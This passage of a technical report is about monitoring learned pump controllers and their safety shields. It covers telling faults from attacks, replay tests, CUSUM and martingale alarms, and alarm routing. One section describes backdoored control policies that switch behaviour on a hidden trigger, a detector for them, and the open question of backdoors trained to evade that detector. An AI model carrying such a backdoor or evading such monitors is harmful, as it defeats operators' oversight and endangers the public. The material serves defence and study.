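| **Link to software updates** | None for wear; an update if retraining caused the poor fit | A changed hash or setting, or access that nobody can explain | No change to the controller or shield; perhaps unusual logins |
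| **Redundant sensors** | Agree, unless a sensor is drifting | Agree if someone altered the controller or shield; disagree if someone falsified one sensor | Agree if the attacker disturbs the real plant; disagree if the attacker falsifies a reading |
| **Innocent look-alike** | A new season or electricity tariff | An authorised update or retuning that nobody logged | Commissioning tests, sensor calibration or an intermittent fault |

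A patient attacker can imitate drift by making small changes over several months, so a gradual onset is weak evidence against an attack. The rows on software and sensors are more useful because engineers can check them against evidence outside the shield log. Tampering with the shield deserves particular attention because attackers have targeted protective equipment before, as in the 2017 Triton attack on a safety instrumented system. A loosened shield intervenes less often, and people rarely investigate a falling count.

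*HydroJEV* (Mu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such patterns can be told apart on a simulated water network with 7 tanks and 11 pumps. Each test case was a six-hour record containing a concealed attack, a physical fault, an unusual but legitimate condition or a faulty sensor. Every method received the same evidence, including ten consistency checks. One check compared a pump's reported status with its flow, and another compared the change in a tank's level with its inflow meter reading.

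On familiar types of event, hand-written rules scored between 0.56 and 0.61, and a general-purpose AI model that returns probabilities scored between 0.62 and 0.64. A perfect score is 1, and random guessing among the four causes would score about 0.25. The evidence therefore helped a good deal in identifying causes, but both methods still made many errors. On types of event missing from its training data, a classifier trained on 200 labelled events scored 0.36 to 0.42 lower than the AI model. Few utilities have even 200 labelled incidents, and those incidents would not include new types of attack.

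Mu and colleagues also built cases in which an attack resembles a fault or routine operation. A falsified stop signal looks like a pump tripping, and an attacker's concealed swap of pumps looks like an operator rotating them. The fast AI model was not enough for concealed attacks, so a slower language model had to review those cases.

Physical measurements show only effects, which is part of the reason causes are hard to tell apart. Ahsan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiation Between Faults and Cyberattacks*, argue that measurements alone separate faults from attacks poorly, because real signals are noisy and recorded incidents are few. They studied software that manages equipment such as solar panels and household batteries. Their method traces how a suspicious measurement travelled through the program to a control command, then compares that path with the software's logs. They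 tested it on five case studies, including one that explored how it could reach the wrong answer. Five cases are too few to estimate an error rate, but the approach suits a pumping station, where staff can compare the shield log with the login, update and network records.

Where a monitor is placed can also help identify the cause. *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales* (Hindy, Luo et al., 2024) simulated an aircraft that steers along a runway by camera, with one monitor on the images entering the system and another on the position errors the system calculated. When the camera was degraded, the image monitor raised an alarm after about 16 samples on average and the error monitor after about 26. At an unfamiliar airport, the error monitor responded first. Both monitors eventually raised an alarm in each case, so the order of the alarms was more informative than their presence.

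The repair worked much better when it matched the cause. With a degraded camera, the squared error in the calculated position rose from 0.17 to 0.885. Replacing the camera brought the error back to 0.175, while retraining on recent images, the remedy for a new airport, brought it down only to 0.428. At the pumping station, retraining the controller to suit a faulty level sensor would be a similar mistake and would leave the fault in place.

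### Hidden triggers in tampered policies

Tampering is hardest to recognise when the altered policy behaves normally nearly all the time. An attacker who controls the training can give a policy a backdoor, which makes it switch to behaviour the attacker chose when a certain pattern, the trigger, appears in its inputs. The trigger may be a single unusual reading or a sequence spread over several steps. *BehaviorGuard* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested backdoored policies on video games. In Breakout, one type of backdoored policy scored about 445 points on average without the trigger and 33 with it.

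They found that a backdoor can leave traces even when the trigger is absent. To respond reliably to the trigger, the policy has to shift the probabilities that it gives to its possible actions. The method first records the mean μₖ and standard deviation σₖ of each action's probability during runs known to be clean. At every later step it calculates a score, which is, apart from a small constant that prevents division by zero,

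score = ½ Σ ((pₖ − μₖ) / σₖ)²,

where pₖ is the current probability of action k, and the sum runs over all actions. The method flags a run if the average score and the share of rare scores are together higher than in 95 percent of clean runs. It separated clean from backdoored policies well in four Atari games. In some games between competing players, backdoored policies had unusually uniform scores instead of unusually scattered ones, so the direction of the change is not a reliable guide.

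For a pumping station, this method could raise suspicion before the shield ever had to intervene, because it examines the controller's proposals. But the log would have to hold the probability of every option, such as each of ten pump speeds, not only the speed the controller chose. The operator would also need a baseline of clean runs. If the vendor's only copy of the policy already contains a backdoor, the baseline will contain it too. Yu and colleagues add that the baseline may need recalibrating when conditions change, and they have not yet tested the method against attackers who train a backdoor to keep the score low.

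### The replay test

The replay test checks whether the running controller still makes the proposals the approved version would have made. Engineers at the station could run it as follows.

1. Export the relevant part of the log and check its chain of hashes.
2. Take a copy of the controller that the utility stored offline at approval, and confirm its hash against the approval record.
3. Load the copy on a separate computer with the same software libraries, and restore the controller's internal memory and random seed as they stood at the first replayed step.
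4. Feed in every logged input in order. Include quiet steps, and include a week from before the rise.
5. Compare each proposal with the logged one. Use the earlier week to set a tolerance for rounding, such as 0.1 percentage points of pump speed.
6. Feed the logged states and proposals into an approved copy of the shield, and compare its executed actions with those in the log.

The earlier week serves as a control. If the copy fails to reproduce even that week, the test setup is probably at fault.

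| Controller's proposals | Shield's executed actions | What the result excludes | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match | Match | Any change to either component since approval that affected these steps | New conditions, a changed plant, false inputs, or a flaw or backdoor in the approved copy |
| Do not match | Match | A changed shield | An altered controller, an unlogged update, a missing input, or inputs altered on their way to the controller |
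| Match | Do not match | A changed controller | An altered or retuned shield, or wrong shield settings in the log |
| Do not match | Do not match | Very little | Updates to both, a damaged log, or an intruder with access to both |

The exclusions hold only for the steps that the engineers replayed. If an intruder altered the controller to respond to a trigger, and the trigger did not appear that week, every proposal could still match. A mismatch does not prove tampering either, because the most common cause may well be something mundane, such as an unrecorded library update. Small differences at every step suggest different software, while large differences at a few steps suggest a trigger or an interrupted input.

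Engineers can extend the test by changing one input and leaving the rest as logged. For example, they can replace this week's electricity prices with last month's and count how many proposals would still have failed the shield's check. The count is approximate, as with any recalculation from the log.

### Working through one week's log

In the week with 9 episodes a day, the station recorded 63 in all, against the usual 21. A cheaper night tariff began that Monday. On Thursday at 08:50, someone used a contractor's account to log in to the gateway, the device that receives electricity prices. Most of the interventions came at night, at the high-level limit. On Thursday and Friday nights they came in short bursts about 15 minutes apart, which could be probing.

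The engineers check the software first. The hashes and shield settings have not changed, and the replay test reproduces all 10,080 proposals and the shield's response to each. This rules out any change since approval that affected these steps.

The engineers next check the plant and its sensors. The changes in level match the mass balance to within 0.01 m a minute. This check would miss a constant error in the level sensor, because a sensor that always reads 0.1 m too high still reports the right changes. The engineers also compare the level sensor with a pressure gauge at the base of the tank, which neither the controller nor the shield uses. The two agree to within 0.02 m. The town's water use was also normal.

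The remaining possible cause is the price. The logged prices match the supplier's published ones until 09:00 on Thursday. For the next 48 hours, the logged price is zero for three minutes in every fifteen. When the engineers replay the week with the published prices, proposals fail the shield's check at the start of only 43 of the 63 episodes, so 20 episodes depended on the false prices. With last month's prices, the number falls to 35, so another 8 depended on the new tariff.

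Of those 35 episodes, 21 are the usual number for a week. The other 14 match the earlier calculation, in which doubling the time above 3.8 m added 2 episodes a day. The new tariff can also explain the extra time above 3.8 m, because a controller that buys more electricity at night will keep the tank fuller.

The zero prices could have been a fault or a deliberate test of the controller. The full log shows 192 spells of zero price, spread evenly over both days and all tank levels. The shield intervened only in the 20 that began when the tank was nearly full, because in the other 172 the tank had room to spare. The intervention records alone would therefore suggest a test, since they leave out those 172 spells. The gateway's log shows a restart at the beginning of every spell. An intermittent fault would produce this pattern, although an intruder could also have made the gateway restart.

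The engineers also check for a trigger by feeding the approved copy a series of prices that fall gradually to zero. Its proposed speeds rise smoothly, so a zero price is probably not a trigger, although some other input might be. Their ranked list follows.

1. **The new night tariff.** It accounts for about 22 of the 42 extra episodes, and the supplier's published prices confirm it.
2. **A faulty price gateway.** It would account for the other 20, and it fits the regular restarts at every tank level.
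3. **Probing through the gateway.** It would account for the same 20 episodes, and the login came ten minutes before the first false price.
4. **A backdoor in the approved controller.** The replay test cannot exclude it, but nothing in the log requires it.
5. **A worn pump, a faulty level sensor or a change in water use.** The mass balance, the pressure gauge and the flow records all count against these.
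6. **A controller or shield altered since approval.** The replay test excludes this for every step of the week.

The first two causes can both be true, but the second and third are alternative explanations for the same episodes. Phoning the contractor is the quickest way to decide between those two. If nobody there recognises the Thursday login, probing becomes a more likely explanation than the faulty gateway.

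## How large a change can be detected, and how soon?

The station's engineers were right to treat the rise from 3 episodes a day to 9 as too large to be chance. At 3 a day, the expected weekly total is 21, and chance alone would produce at least 63 less than once in 100 billion weeks. Smaller changes are harder to detect because daily counts vary a good deal even when nothing is wrong.

The simplest model of that variation is the Poisson distribution, which assumes that episodes occur independently and at a constant average rate. If the station expects μ episodes a day, the chance of exactly x is

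Pr(x) = μˣ e^(−μ) / x!.

At the usual rate of 3 episodes a day, about one day in 12 has 6 or more. If the rate doubled to 6, about one day in 7 would still have 3 or fewer. Raising an alarm on every day with at least 6 episodes would give about 30 false alarms a year, so detecting a doubling requires combining counts from several days.

### Adding up daily evidence

The standard way to do this is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page proposed in 1954. Each day, the engineers ask how much better a rate of 6 explains the count than a rate of 3 does. The ratio of the two Poisson probabilities is 2ˣ e^(−3), and its natural logarithm is

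0.693x − 3.

The 0.693 is the logarithm of 2, because each episode is twice as likely at the doubled rate. The 3 is the difference between the two expected counts, and it is subtracted from the score every day, however many episodes occur. The break-even point is 4.33 episodes, so a day with 4 is slight evidence against a doubling and a day with 5 is slight evidence for it.

The CUSUM score W adds these daily values but never falls below zero:

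W today = max(0, W yesterday + 0.693x − 3).

Without the reset, a quiet spring would leave the running total far below zero, and a real rise in June would go unnoticed until the total had climbed back up. In the invented record below, the rate doubles after day 4.

| Day | Episodes | Day's evidence | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | −0.92 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | +0.47 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 2 | −1.61 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | −0.23 | 0 |
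| 5 | 7 | +1.85 | 1.85 |
| 6 | 5 | +0.47 | 2.32 |
| 7 | 6 | +1.16 | 3.48 |
| 8 | 4 | −0.23 | 3.25 |
| 9 | 8 | +2.55 | 5.79 |
| 10 | 6 | +1.16 | 6.95 |

The alarm sounds on day 10, when the score passes a threshold of 6.93. The threshold comes from a 1971 result by the statistician Gary Lorden. Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024) explain in *Beyond boundaries* that a threshold of log γ guarantees an average of at least γ steps between false alarms. The logarithm of 1,024 is 6.93, so the station's false alarms will be at least 1,024 days apart on average, or nearly three years. The true average is longer, because episodes are counted in whole numbers and the score usually jumps past the threshold instead of landing on it.

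At 6 episodes a day, the score rises by an average of 0.693 × 6 − 3 = 1.16 per day, so it reaches the alarm threshold of 6.93 in about 6.93 / 1.16 ≈ 6 days. At the normal rate, the average daily change is −0.92, so the score keeps returning to zero.

Making false alarms ten times rarer raises the threshold by the natural logarithm of 10, or about 2.3, and adds only two days to the detection delay.

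George Moustakides proved in 1986 that no other method has a shorter worst-case average delay for the same false-alarm interval. His proof assumes that the engineers know the distribution of counts both before and after the change, an assumption that *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means* (2026) calls extremely oversimplified in practice.

### Small changes, falls and silence

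The same calculation gives approximate delays for other changes from 3 a day. Each row assumes a detector designed for its new rate, with the threshold still at 6.93.

| New rate per day | Average evidence per day | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 3.89 | 2 days |
| 6 | 1.16 | 6 days |
| 4 | 0.15 | 46 days |
| 3.3 | 0.015 | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 0.46 | 15 days |
| 0 | 3.00 | 3 days |

A 10 percent rise is practically undetectable in daily counts. A rise to 4 a day can be detected within two months, but not by the detector designed for 6 a day, whose score would still drift downwards because 4 is below its break-even point. Detecting both small and large rises requires two detectors, and each adds false alarms.

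The delay also depends on how common episodes are. If a controller had 3 episodes a month instead of 3 a day, detecting a doubling at the same threshold would take about six months. That threshold would allow one false alarm in 1,024 months, which is far stricter than necessary. Lowering it to 3.5 would allow one false alarm in nearly three years and cut the delay to three months.

Falls in the intervention rate are worth detecting separately, since a loosened or bypassed shield produces fewer interventions. For a halving from 3 episodes a day to 1.5, the daily evidence is 1.5 − 0.693x, where x is the number of episodes that day. Detection takes 15 days, compared with 6 for a doubling, because a drop from 3 to 1.5 is a smaller change than a rise from 3 to 6.

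A fall to zero episodes is much easier to detect. At 3 episodes a day, the chance of a day with none is e^(−3), or about 5 percent, and the chance of none on three given days is e^(−9), or about 0.00012. A detector designed for a fall to zero adds 3 to its score for each day without an episode, resets to zero when one occurs, and raises an alarm on the third day in a row without one. If the rate had not changed, this would cause a false alarm about once in 23 years.

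A period without events is much weaker evidence when the event is rare. Suppose the level switch at 4.5 m has had no demand in 90 days. If demands occurred at a rate of λ a day, the chance of seeing none would be e^(−90λ). Setting this to 5 percent gives λ = 3.0/90, or one demand every 30 days. The utility can therefore rule out, at 95 percent confidence, only rates higher than about one a month. For any period without a demand, the upper bound on the rate is 3 divided by the length of the period. To show that demands occur less than once in ten years, the utility would need 30 years without one, or one year without one at 30 stations similar enough to pool.

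### When counts are not Poisson

The guarantee of 1,024 days depends on the Poisson model, and real episodes can depart from that model in several ways. Clustering is the most obvious. Suppose the ten-minute gap that defines an episode is too short, so every lapse at the station appears as two episodes. The average is still 3 a day, but the daily counts are now always even, and their variance is 6 instead of 3. The guaranteed interval between false alarms falls from 1,024 days to 32.

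One fix is to widen the gap so that each pair counts as one episode. The normal rate becomes 1.5 a day, the guarantee returns to 1,024 days, and detecting a doubling takes 12 days instead of 6. The 6-day figure was wrong because it came from counting the same evidence twice.

*Control Charts for Poisson Counts based on the Stein-Chen Identity* (2023) reanalysed particle counts with a similar result. It deliberately kept an unsuitable Poisson model and set a limit meant to give one false alarm in about 239 readings. The first alarm came at reading 13. The mean had changed only mildly, but the counts varied more than the model allowed.

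If clusters have no clean boundary, engineers can use a model with a wider spread. The usual choice is the negative binomial distribution, in which the underlying rate itself varies from day to day. *Applying cusum-based methods for the detection of outbreaks of Ross River virus* tested a CUSUM of this kind on disease reports, and estimated the extra spread from the mean u and variance σ² of a baseline period:

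r = u² / (σ² − u).

The smaller r is, the larger the extra spread. With a mean of 3 and a variance of 6, r is 3. If the rate doubles and r stays the same, each episode adds 0.288 to the score instead of 0.693, and detection takes about 14 days.

Seasons also increase the spread of the counts. *FluBreaks*, which applied such detectors to Google's influenza data, notes that excess variance generally appears during seasonal rises. But using a wider distribution is a poor way to handle a pattern that engineers can predict. Suppose the station normally has 4 episodes a day in summer and 2 in winter. A detector built on the average of 3 would raise frequent false alarms in summer, while a doubling in winter would bring the count only to 4, below the break-even point.

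Stratification handles this better because engineers estimate a separate expected count μ for each kind of day. The daily evidence for a doubling becomes 0.693x − μ, so they subtract 4 in summer and 2 in winter, and halve μ if the learned controller ran for only half the day. *Risk-adjusted zero-inflated Poisson CUSUM charts for monitoring influenza surveillance data* tested the same idea in simulation. Charts adjusted for risk factors stayed at their target of 400 steps between false alarms, while unadjusted charts were far from it.

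The strata should be defined by things the controller cannot influence, such as the season, the tariff and the town's water use. Time spent near the upper limit should not be used, because it depends partly on the controller and adjusting for it would remove part of the change the engineers want to find.

The expected count is an estimate. If the true rate were 3.6 a day, a 30-day baseline would average 3 or less about one time in 20. The engineers would then design their detector for too low a rate, and its false-alarm guarantee would fall from 1,024 days to about 36. Heidema, Stoepker and colleagues (2026) studied this problem for disease surveillance in *The Poisson CUSUM Chart for Monitoring Small Counts*. The existing advice is to use impractically long baselines or widen the alarm limits, but they found that methods for widening the limits do not work properly with small counts. Their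 exact method keeps the promised false-alarm performance.

A station can reduce the problem by collecting a year of data before it relies on the alarm. If it keeps updating the baseline afterwards, it should exclude the most recent data. *FluBreaks* uses a baseline of seven weeks and skips the most recent week, so that an outbreak already under way doesn't raise the baseline it is compared with.

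### Looking every day

An engineer who tests each day's count at the 5 percent level has a 79 percent chance of at least one false alarm in a month. CUSUM accounts for repeated testing by controlling the average time between false alarms, but it is certain to raise one eventually. A martingale test can instead limit the chance of ever having a false alarm.

The test works like a series of bets against the claim that nothing has changed. The engineers start with a stake of 1 and bet at odds that are fair if the claim is true. In that case their wealth is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value equals its present value. By Ville's inequality, the probability that it ever reaches C is then at most 1/C. This bound covers all times, so the engineers can look as often as they like and stop whenever they choose.

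At the pumping station, the engineers could multiply the wealth each day by 2ˣ e^(−3), where x is the number of interventions that day. When the rate is 3 interventions a day, this factor averages exactly 1. If the engineers set the alarm to go off when the wealth reaches 1,024, the chance of ever getting a false alarm is at most 0.1 percent.

The logarithm of this wealth is the CUSUM score without the reset, so it keeps falling during normal operation. After 100 normal days it averages −92, and detecting a doubling would then take about 85 days instead of 6. One remedy is to start a new test at regular intervals and divide the permitted false-alarm probability among the tests. With twelve monthly tests and a 1 percent limit for the year, each test is allowed a false-alarm probability of 1/1,200, so its wealth must reach 1,200 to raise an alarm. A doubling at the start of a month still takes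 about 6 days to detect, but one in mid-month may not be detected until after the next restart. *E-detectors* (2022) develops procedures similar to CUSUM from this kind of evidence, for data without a full probability model.

Another answer is to vary the stake. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that bets on whether a learned safety function is still valid. The function is higher nearer danger, and if it is valid it should not rise on average from one step to the next. The monitor gives more weight to recent steps and stakes nothing while the recent trend is downwards, which preserves its wealth for when the function starts to rise. A station could apply the same method to its margin, with the sign reversed, without waiting for interventions.

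### Delays in experiments

Cao and colleagues tested their monitor on a robot arm controlled by a large neural network. The 180 faulty runs covered three tasks and six faults, such as rotated motion commands or a constant push on the hand. The arm left its safe workspace in 83 runs without a monitor and in 19 when an alarm stopped it. In one run, the alarm came at step 154, while the same fault without a stop took the arm out of the workspace at step 206.

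The monitor tended to miss the fastest failures, in which the arm left the workspace within 35 to 39 steps, before enough evidence had built up. The tests also used a setting that favours early alarms. Its guaranteed limit on false alarms was about 27 percent per run, although no fault-free run raised one. With the standard setting, 40 runs ended outside the workspace instead of 19. An alarm also does not always mean danger, since in a separate simulation with added disturbances, 47 percent of runs raised an alarm and none became unsafe.

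*Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction* (Luo, Sinha and colleagues, 2022) looks for slower changes. It trains a small neural network to tell which of two camera images is more recent. If conditions have not changed, the network does no better than chance, so a run of correct answers is evidence of a change. Each correct answer multiplies the wealth by 1.46, and each wrong one multiplies it by 0.54. The alarm goes off when the wealth reaches 100, so even a perfect classifier needs 13 answers to trigger it.

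One study used one image from each simulated taxiing run of an aircraft, as the light gradually changed from day to night. Over 100 trials, the alarm came after 14.45 runs on average, close to the minimum of 13. Another 300 trials without a change produced two false alarms. Hindy and colleagues, whose paired monitors the previous section described, used the same method to detect other changes. Both studies compared the method with an older martingale test based on how unusual each new image looks.

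| Change | Samples before alarm, learned test | Samples before alarm, older test |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated aircraft, day to night (Luo and colleagues) | 14.45 | 161.18 |
| Simulated aircraft, noisy camera (Hindy and colleagues) | 14.92 | 38.10 |
| Simulated aircraft, new airport (Hindy and colleagues) | 21.73 | 62.80 |
| Floating robot, noisy camera (Hindy and colleagues) | 23.45 | 31.9 |
| Floating robot, new starting position (Hindy and colleagues) | 18.20 | 58.3 |

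These delays are measured in separate runs. Luo and colleagues use one image per run because images from the same run resemble each other, so several odd ones may be no stronger evidence than one. A station that took one sample a day would therefore wait at least 13 days for this test to raise an alarm, which is acceptable for slow wear. In a hardware trial, Luo and colleagues placed one more white strip over a robot's docking target after each run. The alarm came at run 21, and the robot first failed at run 30.

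Hindy and colleagues also measured the benefit of early detection by simulating 1,000 steps in which faults arose at random, on average once every 100 steps. With scheduled maintenance every 100 steps, there were still 5.6 crashes on average, and doubling the frequency reduced this to 3.8. Repairs triggered by the monitors prevented every crash.

A short detection delay is hard to interpret without the false-alarm rate. Saberi Khomami and Vassileva (2026), in *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, changed the goal of two cooperating software agents after 20,000 training episodes and monitored their rewards to detect the change. One detector raised an alarm 104 episodes after the change on average, but it had already raised about 298 alarms before the change, or one every 67 episodes, so it would probably have raised one in that time anyway. A second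 detector took 251 episodes and had raised about 11 earlier alarms, so its response is better evidence of a real detection. A third, which used the unsmoothed rewards, missed the change in two of three runs.

Operators who need faster warning can monitor a quantity that the plant produces at every step. In *Building Real-time Awareness of Out-of-distribution in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*, Guo, Banerjee and colleagues (2024) applied CUSUM to the prediction errors of a driving model and reported 95 percent faster detection than with classical sequential methods. At the pumping station, engineers could monitor the gap between the predicted and measured tank level, which they can calculate 1,440 times a day. Successive gaps are likely to be correlated, so the engineers would have to model that dependence or average over longer periods before trusting the false-alarm rate.

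### How likely is compromise after an alarm?

Even a reliable alarm can be weak evidence of an attack if attacks are rare. Suppose a station has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being compromised in a given week, and the alarm catches 80 percent of compromises in the week they happen. It also fires falsely in about 0.7 percent of weeks, or once every 1,024 days on average.

Over a million station-weeks, there would be 100 compromises. The alarm would catch 80 of them and also fire in about 7,000 of the other weeks. Only about 1.1 percent of alarms would come from a compromise, but an alarm would still raise the probability of a compromise more than a hundredfold, from 0.01 percent.

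The true share of alarms caused by compromise is probably lower, because the 7,000 false alarms include only those due to chance. New tariffs, worn pumps and unlogged retuning also change the intervention rate, and a good detector will flag those changes too. If they set off the alarm in another 2 percent of weeks, compromise accounts for about 0.3 percent of alarms. Most of the other alarms would then come from real changes that somebody should investigate.

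A detector that caught every compromise instead of 80 percent would raise the share of alarms that are true only from 1.1 to 1.4 percent. Independent evidence would help far more. Suppose an unexplained login occurs in half of all compromised weeks but in only 1 percent of others. Of the 80 true alarms, 40 would come with such a login, compared with 70 of the 7,000 false ones, so an alarm together with a login would mean compromise about 36 percent of the time. This calculation fails if the login and the alarm share an innocent cause, such as a contractor who logs in to retune the shield without reporting it.

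## Who should be alerted, and what should they do?

An alert about a shield must reach someone who can act on it, who is often not the operator on duty. Most shield interventions do not meet the process industries' strict definition of an alarm.

### What counts as an alarm

Three closely related documents guide alarm practice. The Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association first published its guide, EEMUA 191, in 1999. The International Society of Automation followed in 2009 with a standard, ISA-18.2. The international version, IEC 62682, adapts ISA-18.2, and its current edition is IEC's *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022).

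exida's *Alarm Management*, a safety consultancy's guide, breaks the shared definition into parts. An alarm is an audible or visible signal to the operator that equipment has malfunctioned or the process has become abnormal, and it requires a timely response. A signal meant for an engineer or a manager is not an alarm. A limit can also trigger a control action or a log entry without being an alarm, which is what a shield's limit does. Britain's safety regulator adds, in HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?*, that every alarm needs a defined response and enough time for the operator to carry it out before the situation gets worse.

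IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) collects the recommended rates from all three documents.

| Measure, per operator console | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of alarms in ten minutes | About 1 | More than 2 |
| Highest number in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | More than 20 |
| Share of time in an alarm flood | Under 1% | More than 2.5% |

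An alarm flood begins when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes, and ends when the rate falls below five in ten minutes. The target average gives an operator the ten minutes or so needed to assess a problem, correct it and see the process recover. These figures suit large plants with a central control room, and smaller plants may need to adjust them.

Plants have missed these targets by a wide margin. Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* quotes an account of an Esso investigation that counted 8,500 alarms in one 12-hour shift, or about 12 a minute. An acceptable average can also hide bad periods. In an example from Emerson's *Alarm management by numbers*, a system averaged 16.5 alarms an hour, just below the action threshold of 18, but had long spells of unacceptable performance.

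### One alarm per intervention

Suppose the water utility sounds an alarm in its control room whenever a shield intervenes. Even on an ordinary day, these alerts would not meet the definition of an alarm, because the shield has already corrected the action and the operator has nothing to do.

They would also use up the operator's attention. If one operator watches 40 stations like the example, each with 3 episodes a day, one alarm per episode would produce 120 alarms a day, or 5 an hour. The recommended average for everything on the console is 6 an hour. The alarms would cluster at night, because all the controllers fill their tanks when electricity is cheap.

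A single station can send an operator too many alarms in one night. From 02:05, with the town drawing its minimum, the shield holds the tank at 4.00 m as in the first example, cutting the controller's proposed 80 percent to 20 every minute. By 02:40 the operator has received 36 identically worded alarms, ten times the recommended average rate. According to a drilling conference paper quoted in the US Chemical Safety Board's report *Gas Well Blowout and Fire at Pryor Trust Well 1H-9*, recognised standards treat even one alarm a minute as unacceptable.

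At 02:41 the pump's drive fails, jumps to 40 percent speed and stops responding to commands. The level now rises by 0.04 m a minute and will reach the level switch at 4.5 m in 12.5 minutes. The shield is still cutting the command from 80 percent to 20, so it logs another intervention and the operator receives a 37th identical alarm. This is the first alarm all night that requires someone to act, but an operator who silenced the alarm at 02:15 won't hear it.

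### Three routes

A better design sends each kind of evidence to the people who can use it. The triggers and time limits below are suggestions for this station, and a chemical reactor would need much shorter time limits.

| | Control-room alarm | Trend alert | Pattern alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Recipient** | Operator on duty | Control engineer responsible for the learned controller | Security staff on call, with a copy to the control engineer |
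| **Trigger** | Level above 4.05 m, or pump speed more than 5 points from the executed action, for two readings in a row; shield not responding; level switch trips | A detector flags a rise, a fall or several days without an episode | Controller or shield changed without a work order; log records missing or altered; unexplained replay mismatch; trend alert together with an unexplained login; level switch trips |
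| **Message** | "Shield not holding tank level. 4.08 m, rising 0.04 m/min. Trip in about 10 min." | "Episodes up from 3 to 6 a day since 5 June. Mostly at night, high-level limit. No software change logged." | "Shield setting changed Thursday 08:52 from contractor account. No work order. Do not restart or power down." |
| **Response** | Slow the pump through its separate hard-wired control, and check the level on the pressure gauge | Check hashes, run the replay test, compare sensors, and look for changes in tariff or water use | Save memory and logs, phone the account's owner, and block remote access if nobody can explain the change |
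| **Time limit** | Begin within 2 minutes | Begin on the next working day and finish within five; begin the same day if episodes have stopped | Acknowledge within 30 minutes at any hour; find an explanation or call in outside specialists within 4 hours |

**The control-room alarm** would sound at 02:43 on the night of the fault, after two readings, and leave the operator ten and a half minutes to respond, barely more than the ten-minute benchmark. If the drive had jumped to full speed instead, the level would have reached the switch about three minutes after the fault, too soon to rely on the operator.

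Even with enough time, operators make mistakes. HSE's *Control systems* gives 1 in 10 as the typical assumed rate at which operators fail to take the correct action in a well-designed system. With exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, the rate might fall to 1 in 100, but no lower. The utility therefore can't rely on the alarm to replace the level switch.

The operator could also receive a low-priority alarm when the shield has held the tank at its limit for 30 minutes. The operator would then compare the level sensor with the pressure gauge, because a sensor that reads too low could let the tank overfill while the shield appeared to be working. With this addition, the operator would receive two alarms before the level switch tripped, at 02:35 and 02:43, each with an action to take.

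The trend alert goes to an engineer, so it is not an alarm under the standards. It belongs in the utility's work-order system, with a named owner and a due date, not on the operator's screen. Waiting until the next working day matters little because a doubling already takes about six days to detect. A run of days without episodes is more urgent because somebody may have bypassed the shield.

Engineers also have to plan for false alerts. A detector that averages one false alarm per station every 1,024 days would produce about 14 a year across 40 stations. That is manageable if the first checks take an hour or two, so the hash comparison and the replay test are worth automating. The alert message should also estimate when the change began, because the engineer will next ask what else happened that day. With CUSUM, a reasonable estimate is the day after the score was last zero.

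**The pattern alert** goes to people who may know little about pumps, so it should name accounts, devices and times. A burst of interventions is too weak a trigger by itself, so the table pairs a trend alert with an unexplained login. CISA and ASD's ACSC call it vital to understand how an AI system's false positives compare with the base rate of true positives. Some triggers need no statistics, such as an unauthorised change to a shield setting.

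Engineers should pass a case to security staff if they have not confirmed an innocent cause within five working days. A tariff change confirmed by the supplier would be enough to close the case, but a suspected sensor glitch would not.

### Grouping, delay and suppression

Each station can group its shield interventions and send one message per episode, and the control room can combine messages from several stations. If 12 shields start intervening within minutes of a price update, one alert that names the price feed is more useful than 12 that name individual tanks. An alarm with two triggers, such as a high level and a pump that doesn't respond to commands, should also sound only once when a single fault sets off both.

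A delay filters out brief disturbances. ISA's *Basic alarm design* (2024) covers delays and deadbands, which are gaps between the value that starts an alarm and the value that clears it. If the tank alarm starts at 4.05 m and clears only below 3.95 m, ripples on the water cannot switch it on and off repeatedly. But each minute of delay leaves the operator one minute less to respond. The alarm for a level-switch trip should have no delay.

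Suppression hides an alarm temporarily. An operator can shelve an alarm that has become a nuisance, and under the IChemE Safety Centre's definition an engineered safeguard, such as a time limit, should bring it back. Designers can also set an alarm to be suppressed automatically in operating modes where it serves no purpose. For example, an alarm triggered when the shield has held the tank at its limit for 30 minutes is not needed while the pump runs on conventional control. In both cases, the station should hide only the message and keep recording the events behind it. Security staff should be told if somebody shelves a shield alarm outside planned maintenance.

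These choices matter because people who receive too many useless alarms eventually start ignoring them. In January 2018 a gas well in Oklahoma blew out and caught fire, killing workers on the drilling rig. The CSB found from the rig's data that the driller had apparently switched off the entire alarm system at 6:30 the previous evening. Apart from 20 seconds in the morning, it stayed off for the 14 hours before the blowout. The main warning sign appeared during that time, when gas entering and expanding in the well pushed out 207 barrels of fluid.

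Nobody knows for certain why the drillers left the alarms off, but the CSB thinks they probably found them a nuisance, because the settings suited drilling and the crew was doing other work. It also concluded that the alarms would have helped little even if they had been on, since most of those that sounded would have had nothing to do with the gas. Telling the drillers to leave the system on would not have made the alarms more relevant.

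The CSB recommended alarm settings that change with the type of operation. According to the CSB's *Board Action Report* (2025), the drilling industry's guidelines now explain how to set up such a system. A pumping station similarly needs separate alarm settings for learned control, conventional control and maintenance.

The utility can test its alert rules before adopting them. The IChemE Safety Centre suggests working out how the past month or year would have looked under a proposed change. Because the shield log records every step, engineers can run the new triggers over last year's data and count the messages each person would have received. If the control-room alarm would have sounded 200 times and the operator would have needed to act on only three, the rule needs more work.

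### Triton: a fault that only engineers investigated

Sending evidence to the wrong team can give an intruder months of extra time. In June 2017, part of the safety instrumented system at a Saudi petrochemical plant failed. CyberScoop's *Trisis investigator says Saudi plant outage could have been prevented* (2019) covers a 2019 conference talk about the response by Julian Gutmanis, an industrial security specialist who later worked on the case. It reports that the plant received a mechanical and engineering investigation but no cybersecurity one. The investigators attributed the outage to a malfunction, and the plant resumed normal operation.

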